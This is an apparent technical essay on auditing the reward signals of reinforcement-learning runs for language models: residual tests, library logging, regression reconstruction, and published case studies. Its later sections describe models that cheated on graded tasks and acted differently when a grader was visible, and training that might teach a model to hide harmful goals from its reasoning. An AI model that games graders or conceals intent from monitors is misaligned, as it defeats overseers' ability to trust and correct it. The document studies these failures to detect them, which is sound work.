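The residual is the logged total minus the sum of the logged weighted contributions. It must be zero for every rollout, apart from rounding. If the code logs rollout A's format contribution as its raw value, 1, instead of its weighted value, 0.2, the contributions add up to 1.82 while the total is still 1.02, so the residual is −0.80.

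The pattern of residuals often identifies the mistake. The table shows what five errors would produce in the four-rollout example.

| Error | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format logged without its weight | −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| KL penalty missing from the components | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.12 | −0.36 |
| Components of A and B swapped | 0.56 | −0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlogged floor that raises negative totals to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
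| β logged after the controller raised it by 4% | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

Testing every rollout catches the swapped components, whose errors of 0.56 and −0.56 cancel in the batch average. Such swaps are easy to make when several machines score rollouts and return them in a different order. A tight tolerance, such as 0.0001, catches the late β entry. Four-byte numbers are precise enough for that tolerance, but bfloat16, a two-byte format common in training, is not. It stores 1.02 as about 1.023, an error as large as the one the late β produces for rollout A.

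The test works only if the logger records the total at the point where the advantage code reads it. If the logger instead adds up its own components, the residual is always zero, whatever the optimizer received. When the reward has gates or products, as in StructReward, the test should apply the full formula to the logged raw values instead of adding up contributions.

Recomputing the advantages from the totals extends the test to the advantage calculation. If every logged advantage in a group of four is 13% smaller in magnitude than the recomputed one, the code calculated the standard deviation by dividing by the group size minus one rather than the group size. If the mismatch differs between rollouts, the code may have dropped a rollout before computing the baseline.

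A zero residual doesn't rule out an incentive outside the reward. The test can't detect a KL penalty in the loss, per-response averaging, a mask on truncated responses or an instruction in the system prompt. It also passes when a grader is wrong, when two components' labels are swapped, or when one component covers two behaviours, as SimHack's test score did. It can't detect rollouts missing from the log either, so the code should also compare the number of records with the number of responses it sampled.

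It makes sense to run the test before training starts. Verma advises trying the reward code on a few hand-written responses (good, bad and nearly right), since a reward bug looks just like a learning failure on the loss curve. The same responses can go through the logger, ideally along with an empty response and one that hits the length limit.

### What it costs

A run with 512 prompts per step, 16 rollouts per prompt and 1,000 steps produces about 8.2 million rollouts. Twenty four-byte numbers cover the raw values and weights of four components and a dozen other fields. That comes to

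$$512 \times 16 \times 1{,}000 \times 20 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 655 \text{ MB}$$

The logged numbers take up less than 5% of the space of one checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model, which is 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. There is little reason to log them for only some of the rollouts.

The text takes far more space. If responses average 4,000 tokens, their token IDs take about 131 GB at four bytes each, before compression. Storing every token's log probability under the policy and the reference policy adds another 262 GB. A team that can't keep all of this could store the numbers for every rollout and the text and log probabilities for a random 10% of groups, which would take about 40 GB. The selection should not depend on the reward, or the sample will misrepresent what the policy wrote. Rollouts that a filter removed or a server fault interrupted are also worth keeping,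 labeled to separate them from the random sample.

### What TRL's PPO trainer reports

TRL's PPO trainer is a long way from this specification. Hugging Face lists these metrics for the reward, all of them batch averages:

| Metric | Content | Value in the four-rollout example |
|---|---|---|
| `objective/scores` | Score from the reward model | 0.325 |
| `objective/kl` | KL from the reference policy | 10 |
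| `objective/non_score_reward` | "Basically" β times the KL | 0.20 or −0.20 |
| `objective/rlhf_reward` | Score after the KL penalty | 0.125 |

The trainer takes a single reward model and logs a single score, so correctness, format and length don't appear separately. It also occasionally prints sample responses, each with its score but without its KL or advantage. By default, the trainer doesn't send metrics to any external tracking service.

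The sign of `non_score_reward` is unclear. The documentation defines it as β times the KL and subtracts it from the score. An early report on the library, Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same calculation. But the name suggests a reward that the code adds, which would require the stored value to be negative. Both conventions give the same training run, but the logged averages show which one the code uses. In the example, the KL penalty lowers the reward from 0.325 to 0.125. If the log shows 0.20 for `non_score_reward`, the code subtracts it, and if it shows −0.20, the code adds it. Someone who subtracts −0.20 would get 0.525 and wrongly conclude that the run rewarded the policy for drifting. The check should use a step where the KL is well above zero.

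Older documentation from Hugging Face also lists β itself, as `objective/kl_coef`, and histograms of the reward and the KL. The library needed to log β then because it adjusted the coefficient towards a target KL. The coefficient is now fixed, at 0.05 by default, so the missing metric matters only if someone modifies the trainer. The choice of estimator matters more. The setting `kl_estimator` accepts K1, the default, or K3, and this trainer puts the penalty in the reward. Using K3 in the reward collapsed in every run Shah and colleagues tried, and the metric names are the same for both estimators.

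### What TRL's group-based trainers report

Other TRL trainers accept several reward functions and treat them separately. The metrics in Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* include a mean and a standard deviation for each one. RLOO is a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others for the same prompt. Several of its metrics are easy to misread:

| Metric | Content | Likely mistake |
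|---|---|---|
| `rewards/{name}/mean` | Average output of one reward function | Treating it as a contribution, although the weight applies only in the sum |
| `reward` | Weighted sum of the functions | Treating it as the number behind the advantage, although the code still has to subtract the KL penalty |
| `reward_std` | Spread over the full batch | Treating it as the spread within groups |
| `frac_reward_zero_std` | Share of samples whose group has no spread in reward | Treating it as the share of groups that are all correct or all wrong |
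| `completions/clipped_ratio` | Share of truncated responses | Confusing it with the `clip_ratio` metrics, which concern clipping in the loss |
| `kl` | Drift from the reference policy, if β isn't zero | Treating a missing value as no drift |

In the four-rollout example, `reward` would be 0.325, while the rewards that produce the advantages average 0.125. A residual test against the logged `reward` would therefore pass even though the log omitted the KL contribution. According to the documentation, a group with no spread implies that its answers are all correct or all incorrect. But once the reward has a length term, a group whose answers are all correct or all incorrect can still have spread. In the all-correct version of the example, the rewards still differ, so `frac_reward_zero_std` would be zero even if correctness had stopped affecting the updates.

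These averages also leave out the covariances between components, which are needed to compute each component's share of the variance. The trainer partly fixes this by giving every reward function `log_extra`, which adds a column to the table of responses, and `log_metric`, which adds a curve to the charts. A function can use them to save its raw value, gate outcome and version for each response. The documented inputs don't include the KL or the advantage, so logging those requires changing the trainer.

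TRL's GRPO trainer handles reward functions in much the same way. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* sets one weight per function at the start, 1 by default, and labels each function with its name in the code. It labels a learned reward model with the last part of its path, so models saved as `helpful/final` and `harmless/final` would both be labeled "final". The recorded weight can also mislead. Reward functions in both trainers can read the current training step, and the RLOO documentation suggests using this to adjust the reward as training progresses. This would change the incentive while the recorded weight stayed at 1.

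A log should also count how often each component returns None, which a reward function can do when it doesn't apply to a prompt. In the RLOO documentation's two-task example, the dataset labels programming prompts "code", but the programming reward function checks for "coding", so it returns None for every prompt. The mathematics function skips the programming prompts as intended, so half of the dataset gets no score. The residual test wouldn't catch this, because the sum of the contributions and the total reward would both be zero, but the None counts would show it at the first step.

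### What verl and OpenRLHF leave to the user

In verl, another open-source library, the configuration determines where the KL penalty acts and whether β can change. The run record needs to include `use_kl_loss`, which verl's *Config Explanation* lists as off by default, with a comment that it should be on for GRPO. Someone who selects GRPO without turning it on gets no KL term in the loss. The record also needs to include the type of KL controller, because verl's source code uses `kl_coef` as a constant if the controller is fixed and as a starting value if it is adaptive.

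Verma also points out that in verl, the reward function often receives only the response text and the correct answer, without a structured list of tool calls or retrieved passages. Logging code then has to extract these from the text, and a parsing error can look like a change in the agent's behaviour. This is a good reason to keep the original text as well as the parser's output.

OpenRLHF describes a training framework that can take its reward from a trained model, a Python function or a remote server. A Python function can combine several objectives, but if it returns only their sum, the trainer never receives the separate components. The function should therefore log the components itself for each rollout, with an identifier that matches the trainer's.

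A remote reward model server needs its own log because the trainer's commit doesn't identify the server's code or model, and someone could replace either during a run. The documentation's sample command also turns on reward normalization at the server and sets a maximum length of 8,192. With normalization on, the trainer would log the normalized score as the raw value. If the server truncates long inputs, the trainer's copy of a response also differs from the text the reward model scored. The server should log the score before normalization, the normalization statistics and the exact input, since the trainer never has them.

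## Reconstructing the reward of a past run from incomplete records

Few past runs have logs this complete, so an auditor usually has to rebuild part of the reward from whatever survives.

| What survives | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, graders and logged totals | Rescore the responses and compare the sums with the totals | Every component, with a check |
| Responses and totals, but one grader is gone | Recompute the other terms and subtract them from the total | The missing grader's weighted contribution |
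| Totals, plus each rollout's correctness, format, length and KL | Estimate the weights by regression | The weights, if the terms vary separately |
| Only averages per step | Work out which values could have produced the curves | Ranges |

### When the responses survive

Rescoring requires the version of the reward code that the run used. If that code returns only a sum, someone must first rewrite it to return each component separately. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates this step for industrial control systems, using one language model to rewrite the reward function and another to check the new code. An auditor can add a stricter check by confirming that the new components add up to the old function's output on every saved response.

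The auditor then applies the residual test by comparing the weighted sum with each logged total. If only the summed KL is missing from the log, the auditor can recover the KL contribution by subtracting the other terms from the total.

The same subtraction works for a missing grader. Suppose a judge model decided correctness in the four-rollout example, and its provider has since withdrawn it. Subtracting the format, length and KL contributions leaves 1.00 for A and B and 0 for C and D. These are the judge's weighted contributions, so 1.00 could be a score of 1 at a weight of 1 or a score of 10 at a weight of 0.1. If two graders are missing, the subtraction recovers only the sum of their weighted contributions.

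Any mistake in the other terms also ends up in the remainder. If the configuration file gives β as 0.02 but the run used 0.03, the remainders come out as 0.96, 0.88, −0.06 and −0.18. A yes-or-no judge can produce only two values, so four different remainders reveal the error. With a learned score, which can take any value and may itself depend on length, the same error could go unnoticed.

Where it is possible, subtraction is better than asking the judge again, because it recovers the verdict that actually trained the policy.

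### Why a second scoring differs from the first

Judge models can give different verdicts on identical requests. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare the same pairs of answers several times, with the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero. The overall score moved by about one point between runs, but the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts. Close calls changed most often, with 43.4% of exact ties changing, compared with about 5% of the prompts with the widest margins.

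The rate depends heavily on the judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured rates from 0.13% to 9.7% at temperature zero. Higher temperatures make judges less consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased one judge's rate from 2.8% to 13.3%. Numeric grades vary too. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that none of 60 essay scripts received the same total in all six gradings at temperature zero.

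Rescoring therefore recovers averages much better than individual verdicts, but GRPO's advantages depend on the individual verdicts. If the judge had passed rollout C, C's advantage would have been 0.68 instead of −0.35, and B's would have fallen from 0.48 to 0.11. An auditor who has no totals to subtract from should call the judge several times per response and report how often its verdict changes. The original instructions also matter, because the average score fell by 4.09 points when Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions.

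Sometimes the original judge is no longer available. Ayyagari had to abandon a planned comparison when the platform retired an older Gemini model during the study. A substitute may agree fairly well with the original. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports 89–94% agreement when other judges regraded 100 answers. But if 10% of verdicts differ independently, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one changed verdict. The average score can also hide changes in individual outcomes. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini moved Yorke's overall score by 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of the outcomes.

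A saved reward model avoids these version changes, but its scores can still depend on how the code runs it. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, tested text classifiers, which, like reward models, score a text in one pass. The scores matched bit for bit when the hardware, software and batch were the same, but in bfloat16, changing only the batch shape shifted predicted probability by as much as 56.7 percentage points. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) gives a more typical figure for a 4-billion-parameter language model. Processing eight questions at once instead of one shifted the answer scores by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75.

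A shift of 0.25 in a reward model's score would be larger than the whole format term in the four-rollout example. The residual test therefore needs a looser tolerance for reward-model scores, unless the auditor can reproduce the original batches. The auditor has to measure that tolerance on responses of realistic length, because *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that batching disturbed about 55% of one model's steps at one sequence length and none at another. Numerical noise tends to move scores in both directions, so a consistent shift points to a different model version or normalization.

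Code tests and web tasks can also depend on an environment that no longer exists. A program that passed its tests during training may fail today because a library changed, and a search may return different pages. Running known correct solutions in the rebuilt environment gives a rough estimate of how often correct responses fail there. If 6 of 200 fail, about 3% of the correct responses from the original run could be wrongly marked as failures.

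### Rollouts missing from the log

A log that omits discarded rollouts may still contain enough to recover their totals. Suppose D is missing but the log has the totals and advantages of the other three rollouts. A and B differ by 0.56 in total and 0.80 in advantage, so the group's standard deviation was 0.70. A's advantage is 1.28, so the group mean was about 0.124. Subtracting the three logged totals from four times that mean gives D's total, −0.86.

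This works only if the auditor knows the group size and if the code included D in the baseline. It also doesn't recover the reward components, so the auditor can't tell whether D was wrong, badly formatted or simply long. If the code discarded the whole group, no advantages survive and the auditor can't recover anything about the group's rewards.

### Estimating weights by regression

Suppose the configuration file is lost, but each rollout's total, correctness, format result, length and KL survive. If the reward was a weighted sum, every rollout gives one equation. With lengths in thousands of tokens, the four-rollout example gives

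$$\begin{aligned}
w_c + w_f + 0.2\,w_L - 4\beta &= 1.02 \\
w_c + 0.6\,w_L - 12\beta &= 0.46 \\
w_f + 0.4\,w_L - 6\beta &= -0.12 \\
w_L - 18\beta &= -0.86
\end{aligned}$$

Solving these equations gives the true weights exactly. If the log rounded the totals to one decimal (1.0, 0.5, −0.1 and −0.9), the recovered weights would be badly wrong.

| Weight | True value | From rounded totals | Range the rounding allows | Rounded, but β known | Rounded, with a fifth rollout |
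|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.75 to 2.05 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Format | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.60 to 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Length, per 1,000 tokens | −0.5 | +4.5 | −4.0 to 13.0 | −0.52 | −0.55 |
| β | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.018 |

These weights reproduce all four rounded totals exactly, even though they make the length penalty look like a large bonus and put β at fifteen times its true value.

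The cause is collinearity, meaning some terms vary together so closely that their effects are hard to separate. Length and summed KL have a correlation of 0.99 in this group, and correctness, format and length together predict every rollout's KL to within 0.11 units. At the true β, a KL difference of 0.11 changes the reward by about 0.002, while rounding changed the totals by as much as 0.04. The estimate of β therefore mostly reflects rounding error, and the length weight shifts in the opposite direction to compensate.

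The wrong weights still give a combined penalty close to the true one. For a 1,000-token response with a KL of 18, they give 0.90 instead of 0.86. The auditor can therefore tell that long responses lost reward, but not which term was responsible.

Knowing either weight from another source solves the problem. With β fixed at 0.02, least squares on the same rounded totals gives nearly correct values for the other three weights. One unusual rollout would also be enough. The last column adds a correct, well-formatted response of 800 tokens with a KL of only 4, perhaps because it quoted the prompt at length. Its rounded total of 0.7 rules out a large length bonus.

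### When more rollouts help

More rollouts help if their KL varies somewhat independently of the other reward components. Here, KL varies by only about 0.1 units among rollouts with the same correctness, format and length, so estimating β with a standard error of 0.002 would take roughly 19,000 rollouts with rounded totals. If KL varied by 2 units, about 50 would be enough. An auditor should therefore look for long responses with low KL and short ones with high KL before adding thousands of typical rollouts.

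Two terms that always agree can't be separated, however many rollouts there are. If two format checks with weights of 0.2 and 0.3 always pass and fail together, only their combined weight of 0.5 can be recovered. Ridge regression, a common method for unstable estimates, would split that sum evenly, but the even split is only a convention, as it is with Shapley values. Similarly, a regression can't distinguish a component that never varies from a constant added to every reward.

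Extra data also doesn't help if the weights changed unnoticed. *JudgePanel* (2026) adjusts its weights every few steps according to how far each component is from its target. If a length weight was −0.2 for half the rollouts and −0.5 for the rest, and lengths varied equally in both halves, a single regression would return about −0.35, a weight the run never used. More rollouts would only make this estimate more precise. Fitting short stretches of the run separately can reveal such changes, provided each stretch has enough rollouts.

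### A published version of the regression

The closest published method, *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026), is designed to predict what reinforcement learning would produce under a new reward, not to reconstruct the reward of a past run. It combines models already trained on other rewards. To find the mixture, it scores sample responses under every reward, subtracts each prompt's average and fits the weights by least squares. This returns the true weights if the new reward is a weighted sum of the others and the samples vary enough to separate their effects.

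Like GRPO's baseline, this subtraction removes whatever the responses to a prompt have in common. It also leaves one fewer independent equation per group. The four-rollout group would then provide three equations for four weights, so even with exact totals, determining the weights would require a second group.

Hamidieh and colleagues test the fit on samples they left out of the regression. An auditor should do the same, since a poor fit suggests a gate, a floor or a missing term. A good fit is weaker evidence, because the wrong weights above would still predict most new rollouts well as long as length and KL kept rising together. They would fail on the unusual 800-token response, predicting 3.7 instead of 0.72.

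If no logged totals survive, the finished model's behaviour is a poor guide to the reward, because different rewards can evidently change a model in similar ways. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 models on 20 different rule-based rewards and measured how each model's response probabilities differed from the reference model's. These differences varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did.

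### Bounds from curves

When only batch averages remain, the weighted sum still limits the possible values of its components. The two invented runs with identical reward and KL curves both had a total reward of 0.35 and a KL of 5 at step 200. With the configured weights, accuracy must equal 0.45, minus 0.2 times the share of well-formatted responses, plus 0.5 times the mean length in thousands of tokens. Any accuracy from 25% to 95% is possible, because the well-formatted share could be anywhere from 0% to 100% and the mean length anywhere up to the 1,000-token limit.

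Adding the length curve narrows this considerably:

| | Mean length | Possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs, step 0 | 600 tokens | 30% to 50% |
| Run 1, step 200 | 700 tokens | 60% to 80% |
| Run 2, step 200 | 100 tokens | 30% to 50% |

Run 1 definitely became more accurate. Run 2's accuracy may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. These bounds would not hold for a reward that gated or multiplied its terms.

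Correlating a component's curve with accuracy can't show whether that component slowed learning. *MLREF* (2026), a method for designing rewards, correlates each component's reward with performance during training as part of its weighting. In run 1, the length and KL contributions fall in a straight line as accuracy rises, so each has a correlation of −1 with accuracy. Both terms would look harmful even if neither slowed learning.

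### Decomposing rewards before training

Researchers who study how to explain the decisions of game-playing and robotic agents avoid much of this difficulty by splitting the reward into components before the agent starts learning, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes. In an influential version, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), agents learn a separate estimate of future reward for each component. A user can then compare two actions by subtracting one action's estimates from the other's, component by component.

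The same subtraction works for logged rollouts. B's reward exceeds C's by 0.58, which is the sum of +1.00 from correctness, −0.20 from format, −0.10 from length and −0.12 from KL. To shorten such lists, Juozapaitis and colleagues keep the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here correctness alone is sufficient, because its 1.00 exceeds the disadvantages' total of 0.42.

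They also found that an earlier method learned misleading estimates. It trained the estimate for each reward component as if the agent would choose every later action to maximize that component alone, so the estimates didn't describe the policy the agent was following. In a small grid world, the agent stood next to the treasure and kept walking into a wall, because its estimate for gold included gold it could still go and collect.

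Training one model per component to explain an old run would risk a similar error. In *PoEM*'s mathematics experiments, the best single-reward model differed from the model trained on the combined reward by up to 10 percentage points in accuracy or 88 tokens in length. Combining the single-reward models reduced the gaps to at most 1.3 points and 15 tokens.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the approach to simulated landers and walking robots. They treated the bonus for random behaviour as another component and kept the weights outside the estimates, so changing the weights doesn't change what each estimate has to predict. They also measured a component's influence by how much the agent's preferred action changes when the component is removed. As with variance shares, a large component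 that is nearly the same for every action has little influence. Their simplest version learned less well than the undecomposed algorithm until they modified it. Logging components for a language model doesn't carry this risk, because it doesn't change the training calculation.

### Stating the result

An auditor should report each term separately as identified, bounded or unknown. A term is identified if the records allow only one value within a stated tolerance. It is bounded if they allow a range that still settles something useful, such as whether the term was a reward or a penalty. It is unknown if even that remains open. For the four rollouts with rounded totals and no configuration file, the report would look like this:

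| Term | Status | Finding | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and KL together | Identified | A charge of 0.85 to 0.95 for 1,000 tokens with a KL of 18 | Unrounded totals |
| Correctness | Bounded | A reward of 0.75 to 2.05 | Unrounded totals, or β |
| Format | Unknown | Anything from a penalty of 0.60 to a reward of 0.40 | Unrounded totals, or β |
| Length alone | Unknown | A penalty or a bonus | β, or a long response with low KL |
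| KL alone | Unknown | β could be anything up to 0.78, including zero | The length weight, or a long response with low KL |

Each finding also needs a statement of its assumptions and the part of the run it covers. "β was 0.02" is a stronger claim than "β was 0.02 for the first 400 updates, if nobody changed the configured value". Combined terms are worth reporting because they may answer the question that prompted the audit. For example, if users complain about curt answers, the first row already shows that longer responses lost reward in this group, even though the log can't separate the length penalty from the KL penalty.

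## What reward audits of released models have shown

Outside researchers can rarely audit the reward of a commercial model, because the developer holds the rollouts, the graders and the weights. Most public information comes from developers' own accounts of problems they found. Three of these problems are documented well enough to compare with the methods above: a model that kept mentioning goblins, graders that read text they weren't meant to, and a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

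None of the accounts includes reward weights or full component logs. The companies also chose which problems to write about, and they are less likely to have published investigations that found nothing or identified the wrong term as the cause. The cases are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often component logs reveal the cause.

### Goblins and gremlins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an audit that began with a list of verbal tics, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked to add the word to the list. The audit found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and much of it came from users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language.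 Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of other responses.

A prompt that asks for playful language could produce such a gap even if the reward didn't favor either word, so the researchers examined the reinforcement learning data. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare how the reward signals scored outputs containing either word and outputs for the same task containing neither. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

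This required each output's text and task, and a separate score from each signal. The post doesn't say whether the scores came from the original logs or from rescoring.

### How to compare matched outputs

The arithmetic that split the reward gap between well and badly formatted rollouts works for any trait that a program can find in the text, including traits that no reward term mentions. For each task, an auditor subtracts each component's average over the outputs without the trait from its average over the outputs with it. Suppose that rollouts A and B in the four-rollout example contain the word "goblin":

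| Component | With "goblin" (A, B) | Without (C, D) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Format | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Length | −0.20 | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| KL | −0.16 | −0.24 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.74 | −0.49 | 1.23 |

An update on this group would make the word more likely, mostly because both correct answers happened to contain it. Over many groups, such coincidences tend to cancel, leaving any reward component that regularly correlates with the word. Matching by task keeps differences in question difficulty from affecting the comparison.

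How fast a trait spreads depends on how often it appears as well as on the size of the difference. As with the rarely used search tool, even a large advantage has little effect while the word is very rare. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the differences or how often the words appeared in training.

The 76.2% is also hard to interpret by itself. It is the share of datasets with a positive difference, so an average advantage of 0.001 counts as much as an advantage of 1. The number of datasets is unknown, but 76.2% requires at least 21, with 16 positive. On 21 independent datasets, a signal unrelated to creatures would score at least this high about 1.3% of the time. If the audit covered ten such signals, the chance that at least one would do so is about one in eight. Coincidence is still unlikely here, because the usage data had already pointed to the Nerdy personality.

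The reward signal may have responded to the word "goblin" itself or to the playful style of the outputs containing it. Outputs with goblins may be more playful throughout, in which case they would score higher even with the word edited out. Training makes the word more likely either way, but the fix depends on the cause. If playfulness earned the reward, filtering out one word still leaves playful outputs rewarded, and other whimsical words can become more common. OpenAI later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among its models' tics, which fits a reward for the style. The post doesn't report a direct test, which would replace "goblin" with a neutral word and score the output again.

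### Why the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to rollouts with the Nerdy prompt. As creature words became more common in those rollouts, they also increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. An auditor who looked only at the samples without the prompt would have found no Nerdy reward to explain the increase. The researchers traced the habit to its source using the component scores, but those scores did not show that it would spread. The researchers established the spread by counting words over the course of training, with and without the prompt.

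Training would produce equal proportional growth if it raised the word's log odds by about the same amount everywhere. Adding 0.7 to the log odds of a rare word roughly doubles its frequency, whether it starts at one response in 100 or one in 10,000. But a second signal that rewarded creatures under every prompt could produce the same pattern. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, which seems likely, but it doesn't describe the experiment that would settle the question, a run without the Nerdy reward.

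The habit could also spread without a reward, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where a model learns to imitate example responses. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples, so once the reward had made creature words common, some outputs containing them ended up in later training data. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many such examples. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before anyone found the cause of the habit, so the increase could have come from the examples, the reward or both. To tell these apart, an auditor would need to know which model wrote each example and what rewards that model had trained on.

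Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general formula for traits that rise or fall without being a target of the reward. Let $s$ measure how much of a trait an output has, and let $\omega$ be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the trait depends only on the text, its average level changes by

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

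This is a special case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The ratio $\omega$ reflects everything the update did, including any effect carried over from other prompts, so the formula also holds on prompts where a particular reward never applied.

They tested it on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a user's hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of correct hints in training ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate evaluation. The summed covariances closely matched the measured change in hint-following. A component log of those runs would contain only one term, correctness, and its scores would all be accurate.

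The formula requires the models from before and after the update, so it can measure a trait's spread but can't predict it from the rewards. It also doesn't divide the change among reward terms. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this second problem with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

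A learned behaviour sometimes stays mostly within the setting where it was trained. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, unless the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was plainly visible. No one could have predicted from a log of where each reward applied that goblins would appear outside their prompt while cheating mostly stayed within graded tasks.

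### Graders that read too much

A complete record of a component's scores can still leave out what the component was scoring. Models such as Claude write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. Rewarding or penalizing the reasoning could teach a model to make it look good, so developers try not to show it to the graders.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a technical error let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models (learned graders). The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly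 changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

The training code had a score for every episode, but nobody was checking what the grader had read to produce it. The component would have had the same name and weight whether or not the grader saw the reasoning, and the residual test would have passed. Anthropic's monitors of training episodes, which caught about 90% of a set of reward hacks in a test, wouldn't have revealed the error either, because they look for misconduct by the model and this error was in the input to the reward code. Finding it requires someone to check a record of the grader's exact input.

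Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests that reading 100 random grader inputs might have been enough to catch the error. (Redwood is an AI safety research organisation, and CoT is chain of thought, the model's reasoning text.) If 8% of inputs contain reasoning text, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include some. Redwood also describes an earlier error, during the training of Opus 4.6, that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. Reading 100 inputs would have had at most a 1% chance of catching that one, and a 95% chance would have taken about 30,000 inputs. Checking a few inputs from every environment is probably a better use of the same effort, since an error in one environment's code can affect all of its episodes.

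Redwood also suggests altering the reasoning, leaving the rest of the rollout unchanged, and checking whether the score changes. A program can do this on a large scale. Learned graders sometimes give different scores to the same input, so the comparison has to allow for that variation. The test can also miss a grader that takes the reasoning as input if the particular alteration doesn't change its score.

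The same post praises OpenAI for apparently having kept its models' reasoning out of training, and notes how openly those models describe their intent to misbehave. OpenAI then built a system to detect when graders receive a model's reasoning, scanned its past training runs, and found that this had happened there too. The models' openness was therefore a poor guide to whether graders had received their reasoning.

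### What the evidence could not exclude

OpenAI investigated whether the exposure caused harm and shared a draft of its findings with outside reviewers. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* summarizes the evidence. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and a score for how well a model's behaviour can be inferred from its reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that score, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

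Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI that substantial damage is unlikely, but argues that the evidence can't rule out small effects. OpenAI compared graders that saw the reasoning with "blind" graders that didn't, using the agreement rate between two blind graders with slightly different prompts as the baseline. If those two disagree on 3% of rollouts, an extra 1% caused by the reasoning would go unnoticed.

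In Redwood's example, the model mentions harmful goals in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader marks down only those rollouts. They make up 15 of every million rollouts in the whole run (Redwood's post gives 150, apparently a multiplication error). Over a long run, the model might learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning, with almost no change in its average rewards or its monitoring score.

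Whether the exposure lasted long enough to have an effect depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps confidential. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning was exposed to grading in 1.5% of the training and changed 1% of those scores, the changed scores would cover 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI partly addresses this concern with experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning in varying amounts and found that several properties of the reasoning did not change. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to grading pressure than the training of any affected released model did. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but notes that rare admissions may respond to training at a different rate.

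To quantify the remaining doubt, Redwood asked for the average difference between the scores with and without the reasoning text, divided by the standard deviation of the reward over training. If the text lowers scores by 0.005 on average and the reward's standard deviation is 0.5, the result is 0.01.

The average difference in scores can misrepresent how the text affects the advantages. If the text raised every score by 0.1, the average would be large, but GRPO's baseline would cancel the effect. The average would be zero if the text raised half of the scores by 0.1 and lowered the rest by 0.1, even though the advantages would change. Keeping both scores for each rollout avoids this problem because an auditor can then treat their difference as another component and compute its share of the variance.

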